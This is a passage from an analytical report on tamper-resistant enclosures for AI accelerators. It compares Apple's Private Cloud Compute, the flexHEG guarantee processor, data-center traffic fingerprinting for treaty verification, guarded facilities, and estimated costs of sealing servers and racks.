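Apple uses a lighter measure in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too large for an iPhone. In its June 2024 announcement, Apple described photographing the components of each server at high resolution, then sealing the server and activating a tamper switch before shipping. At the data center, several Apple teams check the server again while an outside observer watches. The server then receives a certificate, and a user's phone will not send data to any server without one.

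Like a lid switch, Apple's switch may miss a hole in the side of the case, but Apple mainly uses it to protect the server in transit. The inspections address malicious parts fitted before sealing. Apple's procedure is also easier to run than one for a server in someone else's building. The switch protects users from thieves and suppliers, but it offers them little protection if Apple itself is the attacker, because Apple designs the processors and operates the servers.

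### FlexHEG and the guarantee processor

The most detailed proposal for sealing accelerators is flexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne described in a report for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. They wanted it to let an AI developer prove to a rival or regulator how it uses its accelerators without revealing its models. Rules on accelerator use could cover location as well as the size of training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that accelerators could report their location, so that owners could show they had not passed them to countries under export controls.

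*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives two reasons for favoring new hardware to verify AI computations. Cryptography can in principle prove facts about a computation without special chips, but it remains far too expensive for AI. Without hardware protection, a cheater also has many inexpensive ways to defeat the monitoring.

Under flexHEG, an enclosure would hold an accelerator, all its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor, which checks what the accelerator does and signs a statement if it follows the rules. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), an alarm would erase the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs these statements, and could also permanently disable the accelerator. The alarm circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger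 it remotely. Otherwise, a country buying the chips would have to worry that a foreign government could switch off its data centers.

The guarantee processor must be able to monitor all data that enters or leaves the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne therefore favor an "interlock", a design in which this data passes through a component that the guarantee processor can monitor. They consider the network card the best place for it, because an outside company could replace the card without redesigning the GPU.

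### Counting operations across accelerators

Petrie and Aarne describe one rule in detail, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations of its own accelerator. When the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced that data. The receiver merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count wherever both list the same accelerator. Adding up the counts in the log gives the total.

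Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log for a million accelerators takes up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes they exchange.

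An operator could try to split one large training run into several smaller ones, feeding the result of each into the next as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying unexplained incoming data. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months of waiting.

The rules would have to change as AI changes. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties to an agreement had signed it, for example three governments out of five. To keep an operator from ignoring updates, each accelerator could stop running unless it received a new license every few months.

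An intruder who reached the circuits inside the enclosure might reset a counter or route data around the interlock, so the count is only as reliable as the enclosure. It also depends on the guarantee processor, which a rival would not trust if its designer could have hidden a flaw in it. Petrie and Aarne suggest either publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or fitting processors from three manufacturers and using the majority result.

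### Three kinds of enclosure

FlexHEG could use an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering, one that responds to it, or one that contains a physical unclonable function (PUF). Petrie and Aarne propose developing the tamper-evident version first, since it is enough for inspectors checking past behavior. They estimate that adapting existing seals and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready within one to three years. Inspectors of nuclear materials already use seals and cameras, although researchers have reportedly defeated some of the seals.

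Rules about future use require tamper response, because an operator who plans to break a treaty openly does not care about leaving evidence. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance a lower priority in their plan because they expected companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

A PUF in the enclosure wall would need no battery, but generating its key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The key also passes through wires and registers before it is used, and a laboratory might read it there with a laser. To prevent this, a designer would have to arrange the enclosure so that nobody could reach the wires or registers without first destroying the PUF.

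### How soon flexHEG could work

A guarantee processor could be added to an accelerator in four ways, which differ in how soon they could be ready and how well they would resist attack.

| Where the checks run | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's CPU | quickest to deploy | depends on the CPU's attestation |
| Firmware on existing chips | needs no new parts | vulnerable to voltage glitches, and chip makers must sign it |
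| An added part, such as a new network card | an outside company could build it | easier to separate from the accelerator |
| Circuits on the accelerator itself | hardest to tamper with | takes years to reach most accelerators |

Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that the software option was probably not secure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access, but might be enough for domestic regulation. TEE.fail weakened the case for domestic use later that year, because an operator who can forge a CPU's attestation can also forge a record of what the CPU ran.

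The most secure option is also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the circuits to all leading designs. The new accelerators would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the older ones in advanced AI development. If the makers started in October 2026, the replacement would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large deployments by 2027, which leaves only the quicker, less secure options.

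They estimate that developing a working version with a tamper-evident enclosure would cost between $10 million and $100 million. The one existing prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. This could help check what kind of work the accelerator is doing, but the prototype does not test an enclosure.

### Limits against states

Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the current Level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, but they expect that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They could not estimate what this would cost per device.

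The effort needed to open each enclosure matters more for enforcing limits on computing than for protecting model weights. A state that wants a model's weights may need to open only one enclosure, while a state that wants to escape a limit on its computing would have to modify thousands or even millions of accelerators. If opening each one took a specialist several weeks, the enclosures could make large-scale cheating impractical and still fail to protect a model's weights.

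A state could also help design the enclosure and leave a weakness in it, such as a wall that a particular laser can penetrate undetected. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of sabotage is very hard to rule out.

They argue that flexHEG does not have to be unbreakable, as long as cheating is not worthwhile. As a precedent, they cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with using inspections to make secret violations less worthwhile. The treaty is a poor example because it has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining it.

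### Start-ups and prototypes

At least one company, TamperSec, is trying to build tamper-responding enclosures commercially. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites "Happel (2026)" for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures, but the reference is to TamperSec's website, not a technical paper. In a job advertisement, TamperSec claims that its enclosures prevent "nanometer modifications" to AI chips and stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling rules built into the chip. The job's duties include designing sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests that the enclosures use a tamper mesh.

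The claim about nanometers probably refers to focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits on a chip. jonathan h, who posted the advertisement on the forum LessWrong, argues that these machines can make edits as small as 7 nanometers, fine enough for an H100. He says the H100 uses a newer manufacturing process than it does, but this mistake does not weaken his argument because the older process has larger features.

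An enclosure does not need to sense anything that small, because the beam works on bare silicon in a vacuum chamber. A sensor that detects someone removing the chip from its server would be enough. TamperSec's advertisement gives no test results, so it is unknown whether its sensors do this reliably.

Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, is designing open, tamper-proof hardware, such as GPUs, that can enforce rules like export controls or keep a server secure from a hacker with physical access. The team reports that it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and has raised philanthropic seed funding. Its aims closely match flexHEG's, but its directory entry does not describe what the prototypes can do.

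| Project | Stage | Purpose | Holds an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCER R1 | product, certified only with its server board off | protects keys from whoever holds it | no |
| Apple's tamper switch | in use | protects users' data from thieves and suppliers | yes, Apple's own chips |
| TamperSec's enclosure | company claims, no published tests | protects weights and enforces rules | intended |
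| Team in PL Network's directory | prototypes, no published tests | protects servers and enforces rules | intended |
| FlexHEG | report, with a prototype for measuring power | mainly enforces rules | intended |
| Explosive heatsink, shown at BSides Las Vegas (2025) | trials on GPUs | destroys the chip before a thief can use it | yes |

### Guarding the building instead

Banks relied on the room around the VISA security module to help protect it, and an AI company can do the same for its servers on a larger scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for protecting models at Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It applies the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure facilities, including measures against electromagnetic leaks. Every entrance needs a vestibule that stops one person from following another through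 the door, and the racks that process protected models need radio shielding.

The standard also requires accelerators to protect models against physical attacks on the hardware. NVIDIA's published threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so a data center cannot meet the requirement just by buying NVIDIA GPUs and must also rely on guards and walls.

For checking compliance with a treaty, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that records all the data entering and leaving a data center. It works in several steps:

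1. The device sits on the cables between the data center and the outside world. It overwrites parts of each message where the operator could hide information, such as port numbers, and evens out the timing.
2. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the remaining data and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the full data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes. For each one, the operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the result produces the same hash.
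4. If enough samples match, the inspectors can conclude that the data center had no time left for large secret jobs.

The operator and the inspectors do not have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, lets the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that overwrite the hidden fields, so neither can use those fields to send messages.

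The inspectors could still try to guess the original data. If a hash covered only one token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 200,000, they could compute the hash of every possible token in advance. Cankaya and colleagues recommend including at least five tokens in each hash and calculate that meaningful text would need at least seven.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives needed to store a year of output from 100,000 GPUs would cost less than 1% as much as the data center. They assume that each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, with about 200 bytes of formatting around every token. The output would total 1,260 petabytes and fit on 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The data volume is a deliberately high estimate, though it excludes backup copies. They expect a small team of engineers to develop a demonstration device in only a few months.

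The proposal assumes that someone is already monitoring the building. Otherwise, the operator could run an unmonitored cable or carry results out on a disk. The device makes it difficult to send the results of secret computing out through the monitored cables, but it does not directly prevent the computing itself.

### When each approach works

Guards work well when they answer to the owner of the secrets they protect. An AI company that owns its data center mostly fears burglars, spies and disloyal employees, and it can search staff, install cameras and limit who enters a room. These measures still let technicians replace a failed GPU, which a sealed server would not. A sealed enclosure would add protection against an employee alone in a server room, but the company could probably get much of that benefit by requiring that nobody enter alone.

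Guards do not help when the company that employs them is the suspected thief. Network taps do not help either, because the operator can open a server, read the weights and take them away without using the network. The owner of the weights therefore needs either a tamper-responding enclosure or its own inspectors in the building. Permanent inspectors may be realistic under a treaty between governments, but an ordinary company renting servers abroad could rarely demand them.

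Inspection works much better against widespread cheating than against a single theft. If a fraction p of the accelerators show signs of tampering and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they miss every one is about

(1 − p)^n.

Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators and has secretly modified 1% of them to escape a limit on training. Inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one modified accelerator. If they recognized tampering only half the time, they would need to examine about 600. But if the country had opened a single accelerator to steal a model's weights, inspecting 300 would give only a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the theft would already have happened.

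For this reason, tamper evidence, network taps and random inspections may be enough for a treaty on computing limits, while protecting weights in a rival's possession requires a tamper response within milliseconds. Inspectors would also need to account for every device because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a cheater could tamper with a few accelerators and report them as lost.

Sealed devices and building security can also reinforce each other. If an enclosure takes days to defeat, cameras are more likely to catch the attempt, and an accelerator that stops sending its regular signal gives inspectors a reason to visit. Neither would reveal a secret data center full of unsealed accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues treat that problem as out of scope, and a treaty would need intelligence agencies or chip sales records to deal with it.

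## What a comparable enclosure would cost

An owner who has to leave model weights with someone who might steal them needs a tamper-responding enclosure, but nobody appears to have published a price for a sealed accelerator. The estimated extra cost, which relies heavily on assumptions, is roughly 9% to 34% of the hardware price if a manufacturer seals 100,000 accelerators and 29% to 135% if it seals 1,000. The largest part of that cost is design for the smaller run and usually spare GPUs for the larger one.

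### Prices of sealed devices

The best public price for a Level 4 device is ten years old. According to IT Jungle (2016), IBM charged $12,000 for the 4767, which NIST certified at Level 4 overall, and $9,250 for the older 4765. By comparison, IT Jungle (2025) put a B200 GPU at $35,000 to $50,000, depending on the deal.

Level 3 appliances can cost more than IBM's Level 4 card. *SLED TECH CONTRACT*, a reseller's price list, gives $30,450 for the Thales Luna S700, a network HSM. The Luna Network HSM contains the K7 module (Thales, 2025), which Thales (2024) describes as Level 3. The reseller's list also includes a Thales key-management appliance with no HSM inside, at $43,790. Buyers of such machines evidently pay a lot for software and support, so HSM prices are only a loose guide to the cost of a mesh.

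Private Machines does not appear to publish a price for its ENFORCER computers. Petrie and colleagues described an effort in 2024 to build a flexHEG proof of concept for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Everything else would therefore cost less than $2,500, but the team did not intend the prototype to meet all the proposal's security requirements.

### Certification fees and delays

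NIST's fee is a small part of the cost of FIPS 140-3 validation. In 2026 NIST charges $19,000 to review a new Level 4 module, up from $10,000 in late 2020, and may add $4,000 if the report is complex or poorly prepared. Laboratories set their own testing fees (NIST, *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees*, 2016). *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* (Menting, 2025) estimates that the whole process for an HSM can easily reach $200,000, including consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. Testing quantum-resistant algorithms can add another $100,000.

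Much of the delay is waiting. A typical Level 1 validation takes about a year, of which testing takes two to four months (Lawlor, 2025). In July 2025, Menting estimated that modules waited close to two years for NIST to begin a review. One Intel module that joined the queue in June 2025 waited 250 days, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. The ENFORCER R1 spent at least 215 days in NIST's process under the old standard (sec-certs, *ENFORCER R1*), and its successor, the R2, took at least 14 months under the new one.

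The queue now looks shorter. On NIST's list of 24 November 2026, eight of the 12 modules awaiting review had entered that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix drives, had been there since 2025. Two versions of IBM's 4770 were under review two months after its old certificate was due to expire, so even an experienced maker of Level 4 hardware can have a gap between certificates.

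### The formula and its inputs

The extra cost of sealing one accelerator is

The cost per accelerator of a comparable enclosure is the total cost of design and certification divided by the number of accelerators, plus each accelerator's share of the costs of the envelope and sensors, cooling changes, spare capacity, expected losses from false alarms, and downtime.

The calculation uses a price of $40,000 for each B200, plus 25% for the rest of the machine. An eight-GPU server costs $400,000 and a 72-GPU rack costs $3.6 million, or $50,000 per GPU either way. Real racks may cost more because of their switches and cooling. The hardware is assumed to last four years and lose value evenly over that time.

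| Input | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $10 million | $50 million | assumption |
| Certification | $200,000 | $1 million | Menting for the low figure, assumption for the high |
| Envelope, sensors and battery, per square meter | $2,000 | $20,000 | assumption |
| Cooling changes, per accelerator | $500 | $2,500 | assumption |
| GPU failures per year | 1% | 2% | assumption |
| False alarms per server per year | 0.1% | 2% | assumption |
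| Other failures that stop the whole enclosure, per year | 1% | 5% | assumption |

The closest published figure for design cost is Petrie and Aarne's budget of $10 million to $100 million for a working flexHEG system. It includes a guarantee processor and software that a sealed server would not need, but its enclosure is only tamper-evident, and a tamper-responding one is harder to design.

At the assumed prices, the envelope for a 20 by 10 cm card would cost $80 to $800, at most 7% of what IBM charged for the 4767. That seems plausible for one part of a finished product. A server has about 0.11 square meters of surface per GPU and a rack about 0.12, so the envelope would cost nearly the same per GPU for either.

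A sealed server or rack that raises a false alarm or breaks down has to go back to the sealing site for a new envelope, at the price given in the table. Labor, testing and shipping add an assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for a server and $20,000 to $80,000 for a rack. The machine also sits idle for two to eight weeks, which costs about $1,900 a week for a server and $17,300 a week for a rack. In total, one return costs $11,000 to $53,000 for a server and $72,000 to $390,000 for a rack.

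### A server and a rack

The next table gives the costs that do not depend on production volume. Its spare counts are the smallest that give at least a 95% chance of having eight working GPUs in a server, or 72 in a rack, after four years. By the survival formula used earlier, a server needs one spare at a 1% annual failure rate and two at 2%, while a rack needs six at 1% and ten at 2%.

| Extra cost per accelerator | Server, low | Server, high | Rack, low | Rack, high |
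|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope and sensors | $230 | $2,250 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Cooling changes | $500 | $2,500 | $500 | $2,500 |
| Spare GPUs | $5,000 | $10,000 | $3,330 | $5,560 |
| False alarms | $10 | $530 | $40 | $4,160 |
| Downtime from other failures | $50 | $1,340 | $40 | $1,090 |
| Total, rounded | $5,800 | $16,600 | $4,200 | $15,700 |

Design and certification add $10,200 to $51,000 per accelerator in a run of 1,000, but only $100 to $510 in a run of 100,000.

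| Accelerators sealed | Server | Rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $16,000 to $67,600 (32% to 135%) | $14,400 to $66,700 (29% to 133%) |
| 100,000 | $5,900 to $17,100 (12% to 34%) | $4,300 to $16,200 (9% to 32%) |

The percentages are shares of the $50,000 hardware price. The lowest total assumes that every input is favorable and the highest that every input is unfavorable, so the true cost probably lies between them.

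Design and certification account for 64% to 76% of the total in the small run, and nearly all of that is design. NIST's maximum fee of $23,000 adds only $23 per accelerator. To bring design and certification below 5% of the hardware price, a manufacturer would need to seal about 4,100 accelerators on the low estimate or 20,400 on the high one.

Spare GPUs are the biggest cost in the large run, at 85% of the server's total on the low estimate and 58% on the high one. The mesh is the hardest part to engineer, but it makes up at most 15% of the large-run total for either machine. A rack needs proportionally fewer spares than a server, but on the high estimate false alarms cancel most of that saving.

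Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if their leaders strongly supported the idea. They measure the increase against the cost of the whole data center, including the building, so the comparison here slightly overstates the relative cost of enclosures. With spares sealed in, even the cheapest large-run case would exceed the 5% guessed for a regulation.

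### How false alarms change the answer

The false-alarm rate is the least certain input because no maker has published one for a tamper mesh of this size. The estimate assumes that false alarms come mostly from faults in the track. A rack has 9.6 times as much track as a server, so its false-alarm rate would be about 9.6 times as high, or 1% to 19% per year. Each false alarm would also stop 72 GPUs instead of eight.

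The cost also depends on what the alarm does. If it only erases secrets, the owner pays for a return to the sealing site, which costs about 8% of the hardware price in the middle of the estimated range. Over four years, a yearly false-alarm rate *a* then costs 4*a* × 8% of the hardware price. If the alarm destroys the accelerators, the owner loses whatever value they have left. As a share of the original price, the average loss is

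1 − (1 − e^(−4a)) / (4a).

| False alarms per enclosure per year | Loss if the alarm erases secrets | Loss if the alarm destroys the accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 9% |
| 20% | 6% | 31% |

An enclosure that only protects weights can tolerate a fairly high rate of false alarms because the GPUs survive them, but one that destroys accelerators to enforce a treaty cannot. Keeping the average loss below 1% would require a rack to have no more than one false alarm every 200 years across the 43 kilometers of fine track in the rack's enclosure. Builders would have to run many racks for years to measure a rate that low, so they could not do it before selling the first ones.

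According to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)*, letting the card's circuits touch a metal tool or surface can make it permanently inoperable, and removing its batteries erases the protected data. A company can easily replace a $9,250 card, but losing a $3.6 million rack to a similar accident would be serious, so builders would need to put the battery and connectors where movers cannot touch them.

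### How repair policy changes the answer

Sealing in spares is expensive because the owner pays for GPUs that may never be needed. The owner can instead return the machine to the sealing site whenever a GPU fails, or keep running it with fewer GPUs. The table assumes that the price of ordinary hardware includes four years of free replacement for failed GPUs, and that the builder honors this for returned sealed machines.

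| Policy | Server, cost per accelerator | Rack, cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Seal in spares | $5,000 to $10,000 | $3,300 to $5,600 |
| Return for every failed GPU | $430 to $4,300 | $2,900 to $31,300 |
| Keep running with fewer GPUs | unsuitable if the model needs all eight | $1,000 to $2,000 |

Sending the whole unit back when a GPU fails is practical for a server, which would need an average of 0.3 to 0.6 returns in four years. A rack would need three to six, and each would take all 72 GPUs out of service. It is better to leave failed GPUs in a rack, provided that its software can work around them. Averaged over the four years, the rack's capacity would be only 2% to 4% lower.

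With these policies, sealing in a run of 100,000 would cost $1,300 to $11,400 per accelerator in servers (3% to 23%) and $1,900 to $12,600 in racks (4% to 25%). The low ends of both ranges fall within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne think buyers might accept under a regulation. The saving depends on having a trusted sealing site within reasonable shipping distance. An owner who rents capacity in a country that restricts exports of used accelerators might not be able to get the machine back, and would have to pay for spares.

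Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much the owner could lose. Suppose a company places a model on 100 sealed servers, and the model's theft would cost the company $100 million. Sealing the servers' 800 accelerators would cost $1 million to $9.1 million, including returns. The company would break even if the enclosures reduced the chance of theft over four years by one to nine percentage points.

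### Design time, updates and resale

NVIDIA releases a new generation of GPUs about once a year, and certifying an enclosure takes longer than that. If a manufacturer submitted a sealed server on the day it went on sale and certification took Menting's 18 to 30 months, 38% to 63% of the server's four-year life would be over before the certificate arrived. NVIDIA published its white paper on the H100's confidential mode in 2023, but the Level 2 certificate came only in July 2026, after Blackwell had succeeded the H100.

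Starting earlier would help, but that is difficult if the enclosure depends on the details of an unfinished GPU. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that major changes to NVIDIA's chips take three years from design to release. An enclosure design based on standard rack dimensions could be reused for several GPU generations, so its designers would not have to start again each year. They would still have to allow for more heat with each generation, and a larger cold plate or a different coolant would probably require retesting the sensors.

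Updates are cheap in fees, but approval is slow. NIST charges $5,500 to review an update and $2,500 for many smaller changes, so four updates per year for four years would cost $40,000 to $88,000 in NIST fees, plus the laboratory's work. The delay is a harder problem than the fees, because an operator must either leave known flaws unfixed until approval or install the update immediately and run firmware that the certificate may not cover.

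A manufacturer could avoid some of this by certifying only the envelope and its alarm controller, not the GPU's software. Unlike the R1's certificate, a useful one for an AI server would have to stay valid while the machine was running, even if it made no claim about the software. Lawlor says certificates generally last five years, which would cover a four-year service life if the certificate were ready at launch.

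Sealing also limits the reuse and resale of old hardware. Data centers normally move working parts between servers, but they can't reach parts inside an envelope. The buyer of a sealed machine must either trust the existing envelope or pay to have it removed. If the machine destroys its chips when opened, only a party that can safely disarm the alarm can recover them. The estimate assumes that hardware is worth nothing after four years. If an ordinary B200 would still sell for 20% of its original price, losing that sale would cost the owner another $8,000 per GPU, more than the envelope and cooling changes combined.

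### The price of guards and cages

Published costs for guarding accelerators are also lacking, but a rough estimate is possible from wages. At an assumed $50 per hour including overhead, one guard post staffed around the clock costs $438,000 per year. With $250,000 for a cage and cameras, the total over four years is about $2 million. A stricter site, with four posts and $3 million of construction, would cost about $10 million over the same period.

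| Accelerators at one site | Guards, cage and cameras | Sealed enclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 each | $14,400 to $67,600 each |
| 100,000 | $200 to $1,000 each | $4,300 to $17,100 each |

The second row assumes that the larger site spends ten times as much on security, and both rows use the totals for enclosures with spares. Guards are cheaper in both cases, and the difference is probably larger than shown because most data centers already employ some. As a site grows, the cost of guarding each accelerator also falls much faster than the cost of sealing it, because one guard can watch a door that leads to thousands of GPUs.

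At small sites, sealing servers could be cheaper than guarding them. A guard post for a single eight-GPU server in a branch office would cost more each year than the server itself. If a manufacturer already produced sealed servers in large numbers and repaired them through returns, sealing would be cheaper than one dedicated guard post at any site with fewer than about 180 accelerators on the high estimate, or about 1,500 on the low estimate. Hospitals, military bases and companies that keep servers on their own premises could all fall into this range.

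The comparison assumes that the guards work for the owner of the weights. If the owner suspects the company that runs the building, it would need its own inspectors there. Two people on duty at all times would cost about $3.5 million over four years at the same hourly rate. For 1,000 accelerators that is $3,500 each, well below the cost of a small run of sealed machines. But the company would have to admit the inspectors and let them watch every repair, and it could send them away at any time.

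### Why buyers have not asked for enclosures

Large buyers of accelerators do not appear to have explained publicly why they do not ask for tamper-responding enclosures. The closest thing to an explanation is Petrie and Aarne's list of conditions that a flexHEG system must meet to avoid burdening AI developers. The system should add little to cost or power use, fit standard racks, work with existing cooling and keep connections between GPUs fast, without interfering with debugging or making the hardware less reliable. A sealed server does badly on reliability, since a fault that a technician could otherwise fix in an hour could put it out of service for weeks.

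Intel said it left out stronger memory protection because of the total cost of ownership, and sealing the whole server could face the same objection. NVIDIA and AMD leave the buyer to pay for protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Many buyers own their data centers or trust the company that does, so they have little reason to pay for it.

Customers who place valuable models in buildings they do not trust have the strongest reason to buy sealed accelerators. Their early orders would probably be small, and design would add at least $10,000 to the cost of each of the first 1,000 accelerators. A government or foundation could pay for the design, as ARIA did for the early flexHEG research. The extra cost of a small run, including certification, would then fall to between 9% and 35% of the hardware price, before any savings from cheaper repairs.
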